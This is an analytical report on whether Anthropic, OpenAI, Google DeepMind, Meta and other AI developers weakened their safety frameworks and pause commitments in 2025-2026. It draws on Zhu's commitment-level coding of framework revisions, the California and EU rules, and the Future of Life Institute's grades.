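# Whether frontier AI developers loosened their safety frameworks together in 2025 and 2026

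## Safety frameworks and the claim that they loosened together

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out when one of its models would be too dangerous to train or release, and what the company will do in that case. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks cover only severe harm, such as help with building biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape their developer's control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

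In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Whether the companies retreated together depends on what each company's documents contained and how they changed.

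### What a framework contains

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, sorted the contents of twelve frameworks into nine elements in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The core of most frameworks consists of thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and consequences.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Under the second version of OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means beyond the help that person could have got from the tools available in 2021. Evaluations test whether a model has reached the threshold. Safeguards include security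 for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and limits on the released product, such as filters that block dangerous requests. If the safeguards are not good enough, the consequence is that the company holds back the release or stops development.

An if-then commitment pairs a threshold with a consequence. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) credits Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, with describing the frameworks in these terms.

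OpenAI's first framework, a beta version since replaced, had an unusually clear rule. The framework graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, both before and after safeguards. METR's March edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces the rule, which allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its grade after safeguards was medium or below, and to develop it further only if that grade was high or below. OpenAI's tests found that its o1-preview model could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats. That put the model at medium, so OpenAI could release it. OpenAI later reported that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create such threats.

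If testers had graded the next model high, OpenAI would have added safeguards and graded it again. With a second grade of medium, OpenAI could have released the model. With a second grade of high, it could have continued developing the model but not released it. With a grade of critical, it would have had to stop development as well.

The halt is the last step in a process, and a developer can loosen the commitment at any step. It can raise the threshold, test less thoroughly, accept weaker safeguards as sufficient, or soften the consequence. All of these changes make a pause less likely, though only the last looks like dropping a pledge to pause.

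METR's counts show that knowing only whether a framework has a halting clause tells us little. In March 2025 METR found conditions for halting deployment in eight of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in seven. By December the figures had risen to nine and eight, even though developers are said to have been retreating from such clauses that year. But the counts don't measure how firmly a clause binds, and part of the rise may come from METR reading the same text differently. One of the additions is Nvidia, whose document has the same title in both editions.

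### From Anthropic's first policy to the Seoul promise

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI published a beta framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and by METR's count four more companies joined later. Each agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

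The strongest promise is in the fourth paragraph of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA reproduces in an unofficial copy. In the extreme case, if a company has no safeguards that would bring a model's risks under its thresholds, it promises "not to develop or deploy" the model.

This is a pause commitment, and it covers training as well as release. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and others "as appropriate". The preamble also allows companies to change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly. A company that raises a threshold and publishes its reasons can therefore argue that it has kept the commitment, even though it will now build a model it would once have held back.

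There is no sign that any signatory has withdrawn from the Seoul commitments. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), had logged only one update by June 2026, which added companies. This is weak evidence, because the government doesn't have to record departures. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments is stronger evidence. The version dated 23 July 2026 still lists the Seoul commitments, five months after the company dropped the pause commitment from its own framework.

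At the end of 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not published the framework they had promised: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Their failure to carry out the commitment is not evidence for or against loosening, because they had no framework to loosen.

### Framework, usage policy, contract and conduct

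News reports often conflate a developer's safety framework, its usage policy, its customer contracts and its conduct. The framework covers the developer's own decisions about training and release. The usage policy sets out what customers may do with the product. A contract sets the terms for one customer, which may differ from the usage policy, and the public seldom sees it. The company's conduct can differ from what any of these documents contain.

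The Axios article covers both the pause pledges and the growing use of commercial AI by armed forces. Both may be retreats, but a rule against military use normally belongs to a usage policy, and a developer can drop it without changing its safety framework. A developer can also keep its usage policy unchanged and make a military exception in a contract.

A framework's text and a company's conduct can also change independently. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave up its pause commitment in February 2026 without lowering any safeguard already in place. It loosened a promise about the future. A company can just as easily keep a strict text and ignore it. Anyone can check a change of text by comparing two versions, but checking conduct takes knowledge from inside the company.

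Anthropic now has two frameworks. It describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, and in December 2025 it also published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. This complicates the comparison, because a commitment removed from one framework may appear in the other.

### What the law adds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, and review it at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except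 for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties.

SB 53 does not set how strict a framework must be. A developer must describe its approach to thresholds and safeguards, but it chooses the thresholds, and the statute does not require it to pause. A developer may lawfully loosen its framework as long as it publishes the result and gives a reason. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity, so a framework written only to satisfy SB 53 need not cover lawful use by the American military.

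The law may even give developers a motive to loosen their frameworks. A company that breaks its own framework now risks a penalty, whereas before 2026 it risked embarrassment, and a strict, exact promise is easier to break than a vague one.

The corresponding text in the European Union is the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted. Companies sign it voluntarily. Following it helps them show that they comply with the EU's AI Act but is not conclusive evidence. They may also demonstrate compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which lists 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission starts enforcement.

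Signatories take on somewhat more than California demands:

- Every update to a framework needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the text changed.
- The EU's AI Office must get unredacted access to the update within five business days of its confirmation.
- The company must assess its framework at least every twelve months after a model goes on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework no longer works. The assessment has to cover any instances in which the company failed to follow its own text.
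- The framework must stay "at least state-of-the-art", with measurable tiers of risk, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

The last duty comes closer to setting a minimum standard for what a framework contains than any other duty in either regime. It is hard to tell how firm that minimum is, because the state of the art may drop if several leading developers loosen their frameworks.

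Zhu finds a gap in both regimes, which let a company give a general account of its reasons without listing the individual commitments that changed. The law has made revisions easier to notice, but not much easier to understand.

### Four premises

The July 2026 finding came from the latest AI Safety Index, for which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies, largely on public documents. Axios cautions that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns, which is a reason to check the finding against the public texts. A larger problem is that "weakened or eliminated" can mean anything from deleting a promise to adding a condition to one. As Axios reports it, the finding also gives no dates for the changes and establishes no cause, although the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, speaks of companies "racing".

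To get from there to the claim that developers loosened their frameworks together, one has to accept four premises:

1. The texts loosened, meaning that after the changes the commitments bound their developers less.
2. Several developers loosened their texts.
3. They did so at about the same time.
4. A shared cause explains it.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. For example, texts could have loosened, but mostly at one company. Zhu's collection holds nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of xAI's, four of Google DeepMind's and two each from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver. He found no second labelled version for the other five of the twelve developers. A raw count of loosened commitments will therefore lean towards Anthropic, because it revises most, and could make changes largely at one company look like an industry trend.

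Several developers may instead have loosened their safety frameworks years apart. "About the same time" is meaningless without a defined window, and a two-year window would include most of the revisions ever made. Zhu counts nineteen successive revisions across seven companies since 2023, so some will fall close together by chance.

Legal deadlines could also explain why the changes coincided, even if each company loosened its framework for its own reasons. California's yearly reviews and the EU's twelve-month assessments push companies to revise on similar schedules. During these revisions, one company might drop a commitment because a test had proved unworkable, and another because a safeguard was too expensive.

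"Shared cause" can mean either common pressure or a response to rivals. Common pressure comes from outside the companies, for example from a new law or a change of government, and moves several of them at once. In a response to rivals, one company changes because another has changed or has failed to match it. Anthropic gave the second kind of reason in February 2026, when it argued that some of its commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. Williams and Freund worried that competitors would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Such imitation takes months, so changes spread widely over time would count against common pressure much more than against a response to rivals.

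## What counts as loosening, and how often revisions do it

A new version of a safety framework can change dozens of sentences at once. The company usually describes it as an improvement, and critics usually find something in it to call a retreat. Checking whether a framework loosened therefore requires a rule for sorting changes that does not depend on who describes them. Zhu wrote such a rule and applied it to twelve revisions by seven developers.

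### The coding rule

Zhu compares versions one commitment at a time. A commitment is a statement in which the company undertakes to do something, at any strength from "must" to "may". Descriptions of current practice also count, as firm promises, because readers of a policy expect the company to keep doing what it says it does. Definitions, general remarks about risk and reports of past tests don't count.

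For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage in the newer version that governs the same thing, even if it had moved to another section. He calls a change material if it alters at least one of six features:

- The scope, such as the kinds of model or risk that the commitment covers.
- The threshold or trigger. Naver, a South Korean internet company, once aimed to test its systems every quarter, and sooner if their performance had risen sixfold. Its 2026 version has no such trigger.
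- The actor. In August 2025 xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.
- The strength of the obligation. Google DeepMind once wrote that it "will" update its safety case (its argument that a model is safe enough) through adversarial testing. It later wrote that it "may" do so if necessary.
- The disclosure, meaning what the company reveals and to whom.
- The consequence, meaning what the company must do once a test has come out a certain way.

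The wording of a commitment has four levels of strength. "Must", "will" and plain statements of practice are the strongest, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". For lists, if a company promises to test for several dangers "including" a named one and later deletes the name, the change is material because the old wording guaranteed that test. The deletion is not material if the old text introduced the danger with "for example".

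Zhu then classified each commitment in the older version as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. A relocated commitment now appears only in a companion document or in a section of non-binding recommendations. He classified commitments that appear only in the newer version as added. Zhu counts the weakened, removed and relocated commitments together as loosening.

Some changes strengthen a framework in one way and weaken it in another. For example, a company might start testing its models twice as often but stop inviting outside testers. Zhu counts every mixed change as weakened. This is defensible, because otherwise a company could make up for the loss of an outside check with extra procedure. But the rule can only push the total towards loosening, so it matters how many mixed changes there are.

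Zhu rejected the simpler measure of counting every edit because it would have mixed rewording with real change. He also rejected counting only changes in verbs, such as from "will" to "may", because that would have missed changes of scope, actor and consequence, which together make up most of the material changes he found.

### Hard cases

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a commitment to develop plans for auditing the company's security. Anthropic expected these audits to include independent checks of its risk assessments and periodic tests by well-known outside experts. Version 3.0 of the policy has no such passage. The closest remaining text is in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, where the company states more briefly that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed.

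Zhu codes this promise as relocated, so it adds to the count of loosened commitments. The move could instead be seen as tightening, since a promise may bind the company more in a legally required document than in a voluntary one. But the compliance framework mainly covers models that Anthropic releases to outsiders, according to the evidence compiled for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). It is also harder to check, because Anthropic has taken the three earlier versions off the website that hosted them. Outsiders can read its list of changes but cannot compare the texts. Coding such promises differently would barely change the count, because Zhu found only eight relocated commitments.

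A promise that a company could not have kept is harder to classify. Anthropic's older policy committed it to deleting a model's weights in some circumstances, and version 3.0 drops that commitment. Anthropic explained that it wanted commitments that were difficult but achievable for a company acting alone. If Anthropic would have broken the old promise, that promise protected nobody, and a modest replacement that it keeps might do more good.

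Under Zhu's rule this is still loosening, and that seems right. The rule concerns what the text obliges the company to do, and a company that no longer has to delete anything is less bound than before, whether or not it had a good reason for the change. If the definition made an exception for unattainable promises, a company could escape the label by declaring a promise unattainable, and outsiders would struggle to check. "Could not" may also mean "could not without losing ground to rivals", which is a choice about tradeoffs. The drawback of the stricter definition is that a count of loosened commitments does not measure how much danger the changes added.

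A company can also shorten its framework without changing what it does. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework listed the sources the company would use to monitor released models, while version 3.0 refers only to "post-market monitoring". The company may still use the same sources, but Zhu counts the change as a weakening because nobody can now hold the company to the list.

OpenAI is a clearer example of a company loosening a commitment while keeping up at least some of the practice. Its beta framework committed it to keep enabling external research and government access for model releases. In the second version, Zhu found only a clause that lets OpenAI use outside evaluators at its discretion, so the company is no longer obliged to continue if outside testing becomes slow, expensive or embarrassing. Yet in 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly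 because of its varied work with external testers.

### How often changes loosen a commitment

Zhu's collection has nineteen pairs of consecutive versions, and he traced twelve of them in full. Five of the seven he left out are Anthropic revisions for which the company had published a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. As a check, he separately traced one of those five, the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. Of its 61 commitments, 56 stayed the same, four weakened and one was new, so at least this minor revision also leaned towards loosening, though it changed very little.

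The labels do not capture every revision. Zhu found nine files that a developer had replaced without changing the version number. Most of these replacements corrected typing errors or links, but Meta's, in March 2025, narrowed its whole framework so that it no longer covered models that only match the most capable ones available.

The twelve pairs yielded 710 commitments, 173 of which appeared only in the newer version. Of the older commitments, 306 changed materially. Zhu found that 230 of these changes (75%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 80%) loosened a commitment and the other 76 tightened one. He was not drawing a sample from a larger set of revisions, so the interval treats the revisions that happened as one outcome of a process that could have turned out differently.

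The 75% is the share of changes that loosened a commitment, not the share of all commitments that loosened. Of the about 537 commitments in the older versions, roughly 43% loosened, 43% came through without material change, and 14% tightened.

The rule for mixed changes matters somewhat. Zhu marked 54 changes as mixed, and without them the share of loosening falls to 70%. Counting all 54 as tightening, the most generous reading, would lower it to 58%. Leaving out relocated commitments makes no difference. Leaving out Anthropic, which supplied the most changes, lowers the share to 67%, so the result does not depend on one company. In nine of the twelve pairs, most changes loosened commitments.

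The 173 additions are a more serious complication. Zhu leaves them out of the 75%, although a new commitment normally binds a company more than no commitment. If they all counted as tightening, loosening would account for only about 48% of material changes. That figure is too low, because Zhu's definition of a commitment includes statements that a company "may" do something, so a new but empty sentence counts as much as a new duty. Meta's 2026 revision alone supplied 57 of the additions, and without Meta the figure would be 55%. Naver's additions are also overcounted, because only an English summary of its first framework is public, and details missing from the summary look new in the second version.

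The developers wrote longer frameworks with more commitments, but they also weakened or dropped many existing ones. Zhu's count supports the claim that existing commitments loosened. It does not establish that each framework as a whole now binds its developer less, because that depends on what the new commitments are worth compared with the old ones.

### What the companies disclosed about the changes

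Zhu mainly wanted to know whether a reader could learn of these changes from the company's own account, such as a changelog or an announcement. He sorted them into three groups. A change is announced if a reader can tell from the account which commitment changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account refers to the commitment, or to the class it belongs to, but leaves out the direction or the substance. It is silent if the account refers to neither the commitment nor its class.

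Microsoft announced one change only partially. In its first framework, it promised a discussion every six months on how to improve the document, and in the 2026 version it promises one every twelve months. Microsoft wrote in the changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", but did not say that the interval had doubled.

A strict reading counts partial announcements as failures to disclose, and a lenient reading does not. For example, the small Anthropic revision that Zhu traced as a check made five material changes. In its written summaries, Anthropic identified three, named the subject of a fourth without giving its direction, and left out the fifth. For a reader who has only those summaries, Anthropic failed to disclose two of the five changes (40%) on the strict reading and one (20%) on the lenient reading. A reader who also has the redline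 can find all five.

The eight traced revisions for which companies gave some account contained 392 material changes, including additions. The companies announced 140 of these changes, partially announced 134 and left out 118. The undisclosed share is therefore 64% if partially announced changes count as undisclosed, and 30% if they don't. These figures exclude xAI's four revisions because the company published no account of any of them.

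Zhu finds this many omissions partly because he counts each change separately. If a company mentions one change to a section but omits two others, he records two omissions, although a reader might fairly say the company had flagged the section. When he counted by section, the shares fell to 49% and 20%.

On the strict reading, companies also failed to identify a larger share of the loosened commitments (70%) than of the tightened ones (52%). On the lenient reading, the shares were 33% and 30%, too close to tell apart. Companies were about as likely to mention the subject of a loosened commitment as that of a tightened one, but they were less likely to state clearly which way the loosened one had moved.

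Zhu compares two explanations from the study of organisations. The first, from Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger space shuttle disaster, is that specialised staff each see only their part of an organisation. A changelog would then list the changes its authors had in mind and miss the rest, whether they loosened or tightened the framework. The second is that organisations display their formal rules to outsiders and say less about what they relax. Zhu thinks the changelogs' tilt towards reporting tightening fits the second explanation better, although he draws no conclusion about intent. The case is weaker on the lenient figures than on the strict ones. Staff who are proud of a new safeguard may also describe it in more detail, which would produce the same tilt.

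Under either explanation, a survey of company announcements would miss many of the changes, so the only reliable way to tell whether the industry loosened its frameworks is to compare the texts.

### How far to trust the count

Zhu was the only human coder. Anthropic's Claude models first coded all 710 commitments and did most of the checking. Zhu then judged 244 of the codes one by one. He accepted the other 466 after looking at 45 of them and changing one. He also wrote the coding rules and had a hypothesis about the answer.

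Two models that had taken no part in the first pass coded a sample of fifty commitments. On the direction of changes, their agreement with Zhu scored 0.92 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On whether a company had announced a change, the score was about 0.6, below the 0.667 that Klaus Krippendorff requires even for tentative conclusions. The lenient figure for disclosure fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the share of loosening moved only from 77% to 75%.

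Agreement between models does not show that they are right, since all of them followed the same rulebook and came from the same company. In the sample of fifty, the share of loosening was 78% and 77% by the two models' codes and 85% by Zhu's. This suggests that his codes may slightly overstate loosening, though not by enough to reverse the result. There is no sign that Claude treated Anthropic leniently, since the share of loosening is higher when Anthropic's revisions are included.

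Zhu also has no figures for other regulated industries, as he acknowledges, so he can't tell whether the rate of silence is high. The 75% lacks a comparison too. The first frameworks dealt with tests and safeguards that hardly existed when the companies wrote them, and one might expect any such document to lose some of its early promises once companies applied it. If banks' risk policies or airlines' safety manuals lost promises at the same rate in their first three years, the figure would look ordinary.

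A count of broken or softened promises also depends on what each framework promised at the start. A framework with many exact promises contains more that can be weakened than a vague one, so a company that never promised much will do well on the count. That is not evidence of greater caution.

The most important limit of Zhu's count is that it gives every commitment equal weight. Microsoft's change from a discussion every six months to one every twelve counts as one loosened commitment, and so does Anthropic's decision to give up its unilateral promise to pause training. The count would mislead if a company made ten trivial changes in one direction and one grave change in the other. Zhu's result is good evidence of the general direction of revision, but it is little evidence of severity, which one has to judge by reading the clauses.

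### Assessments of whole frameworks

One can also grade each framework as a whole, rather than follow single promises over time. The most detailed attempt, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scores twelve companies' texts against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and are grouped under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Scores on each criterion range from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (fully met), and "may consider" earns less than "will".

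Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that much of the shortfall is not due to technical difficulty. But the scores measure only what a company has written in its framework, so they leave out strong internal practices that the framework omits and don't reflect how well the described processes work.

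Stelling and colleagues also concluded that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening without changelogs and reasons. Zhu's method can show that a promise now binds less, but not whether dropping the promise was a sensible response to new evidence. A changelog with reasons would help, though the company whose conduct is in question would supply those reasons.

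The Future of Life Institute's index covers more ground in less depth. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. They had public documents and questionnaire answers from five of the companies. Each reviewer graded only the areas they knew, from A to F, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

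Only four of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks. The institute took those four from SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their work, and SaferAI also supplied some of the underlying evidence. The two assessments are therefore not independent, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. The table compares the overall 2025 scores from Stelling and colleagues with the institute's grades.

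| Company | Framework score, 2025 | Framework grade, summer 2026 | Overall grade, winter 2025 | Overall grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | D | F |
| Z.ai | no framework | D- | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | no framework | D- | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | no framework | F | D | F |
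| Mistral | no framework | F | not graded | F |

Anthropic has the best framework grade even though the reviewers criticised its retreat most sharply. A framework can loosen and still be stricter than its rivals. The 2025 score and the 2026 grade also apply to different texts. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's version 2.2, which still had the pause commitment, and the institute's reviewers assessed version 3.2, which did not. For xAI, the institute's evidence sheets list the August 2025 framework, although xAI had published a newer one that December.

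The overall grades of the four companies that the institute accuses of retreating on pauses did not generally decline. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's grades stayed the same and Meta's rose. OpenAI's fell from C+ to C in the institute's table, but the accompanying text lists the same score of 2.28 as a C+, so the grade may not have fallen. These comparisons are poor evidence about frameworks, because frameworks are one of six areas graded and the institute had added a new reviewer and indicators for safety incidents and military use.

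The institute is much more direct about pauses. It says the four companies "weakened or voided" their pledges, and that some of them made their commitments depend on competitors. It also finds that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which fits the many additions Zhu counted.

The summary presents the pause finding as the view of the reviewers in general, but the detailed discussion attributes much of it to individuals. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the discussion also attributes the observations about OpenAI's rollback and Google DeepMind's voided commitments to a single reviewer. The institute urges Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreats on pausing, but its advice to OpenAI and Meta does not mention pauses. The case against those two may be weaker, or the institute may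 consider other failings more urgent.

Axios's report cautioned that the panel leans towards strong concern about AI risk, and the panel's membership gives this some support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has long warned about loss of control over AI. David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and Sneha Revanur founded a group that campaigns for regulation. The panel also includes academics in machine learning and governance. The institute says it chose members without conflicts of interest, but concedes that their backgrounds shape their judgments. Some of the indicators reflect the institute's own priorities. One records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and another records whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. Both fall under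 information sharing, so they affect the overall grades but not the framework grades.

A worried panel will probably give lower grades than a relaxed one, so readers who think the worry is excessive have reason to discount those grades. The claim about pauses, however, is about published wording, so anyone can check it by comparing the old and new clauses, whatever they think of the people making the claim.

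## Unilateral pause commitments at Anthropic and Meta

A pause commitment has four parts: a trigger, the activity that stops, a person or body that decides, and a condition that ends the pause. The trigger is usually a test result combined with a missing safeguard. The activity can be training, use inside the company, release to customers, or all of these. The commitment is unilateral if the company has to stop regardless of what its competitors do.

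A company can loosen one part of a clause without changing the others, so a fair comparison of old and new clauses has to go part by part.

### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic organised its first policy by AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. ASL-2 was the baseline. The ASL-3 rules for released models were mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

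In version 1.0, as Zhu quotes it, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level. A gap at any level was enough to trigger the commitment, and the pause would end when Anthropic closed the gap. But "and/or" allowed the company to keep training and delay only the release. Williams and Freund also point to an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

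Version 2.0, of October 2024, had no sentence like this. The nearest counterpart Zhu found is a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic cannot put in place at once. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could approve interim measures that were faster or simpler than the full safeguards, as long as they provided the same level of assurance. With such measures, Anthropic could continue where version 1.0 would have required a pause or a delay.

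Zhu codes this as a weakening that Anthropic did not disclose. The changelog suggested the opposite, since Anthropic wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reprints that entry. The description is defensible if an equally protective stopgap counts as an adequate safeguard, but it hides the loss of the general rule.

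Anthropic kept a narrower pause commitment. Under version 2.2, of May 2025, it would measure a model's capabilities during pretraining, the long first stage of training. If the model was at least as capable as one that required the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic would pause training until it had implemented the standard and established that the standard was sufficient. The changelog entries for versions 2.1 and 2.2 don't list this clause as new, so it probably dates from version 2.0. If so, in 2024 Anthropic replaced a general pause with a specific one that protected against the theft of model weights, and covered the remaining cases with stopgaps.

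The second generation of the policy also had a wider exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the old commitments were conditional in principle. The 2025 pause commitment was therefore unilateral only until another developer triggered the exception.

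Anthropic also made the pause easier to end, without changing the pause clause, by lowering the security standard it had to meet. Version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the list of attackers that the ASL-3 Security Standard had to stop. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic announced the change, saying that few employees could steal a model and that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a released model than by stealing one. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month.

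Despite these changes, Anthropic continued to state the general promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) opens by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which remained in force until February 2026, opens with the same sentence.

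### Delay only with a lead

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole text of its safety framework with version 3.0. Zhu found that this revision materially loosened 56 existing commitments and tightened four. The new version contains no general promise to hold back a model that lacks adequate safeguards. Duties to delay now appear in an appendix about competitors and apply only to a "highly capable" model. Anthropic defined this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

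Anthropic undertakes to delay the development and release of such a model in two situations:

- Anthropic is in the lead. It has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
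- All competitors are careful. There is strong evidence that every developer with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until it at least matches their efforts to reduce risk.

The appendix does not require a delay in a close race with a careless competitor, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most. It also does not require one for a model that is not highly capable in the defined sense but is dangerous in some other way, such as by helping people build biological weapons.

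Starting with version 2.0, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was far enough from a capability threshold, so doubt was a reason for more safeguards. Under version 3.0, doubt about competitors is a reason not to delay, because the duty to delay in the first situation applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgment.

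The judgment rests mainly with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They approve the Risk Report, Anthropic's new assessment of the danger from its models, and decide on any plans that follow. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps appoint the board, must also approve the report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add little to the risk other companies already create. Version 3.0 does not require anyone outside the company to confirm that a lead exists or has disappeared.

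Anthropic has not changed the wording of either delay duty since. In version 3.1, of April 2026, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This addition is weak because it doesn't require a pause, and Anthropic described the change as mostly clarification. Version 3.2 gave the trust more power over external reviews and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but neither affects when Anthropic must delay.

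Version 3.4, of July 2026, affects Anthropic's pause commitment by redefining "highly capable". A model now qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is a plausible main cause. Anthropic now measures the doubling against the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and against the pace it would otherwise expect, instead of against the pace from 2018 to 2024. It added that a constant overall pace would not meet the test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. These changes make the speed test harder to meet if progress had already accelerated for other reasons, but the staff replacement test adds another way to reach the threshold. Zhu, who settled his coding rules in September 2026, lists no later version.

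### The argument from competition

Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what all developers do, so one company's restraint may achieve little or even backfire. Suppose Anthropic stops for a year to improve its security while a rival with weaker safeguards keeps going. At the end of the year, the rival has the most capable model, and Anthropic has less influence and is less able to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic writes that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

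Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real. But it is a clearer reason for an exception to a pause commitment than for removing the commitment, and Anthropic already had an exception for careless rivals. The larger change is to the starting point. Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund describe it, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

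In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to cross a dangerous threshold before a rival does. He is right about most cases. Anthropic does have a duty to delay when it is in the lead, but only for highly capable models and only when the lead is significant.

Anthropic could have kept the old commitment and used its exception. Williams and Freund think this would have given the company a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. The criticism is fair, but version 3.0 does not remove this incentive, because Anthropic may still defend a decision by comparing itself with its competitors. It must now do so more openly, by describing in its Risk Report what it knows about them and how the comparison affected its assessment.

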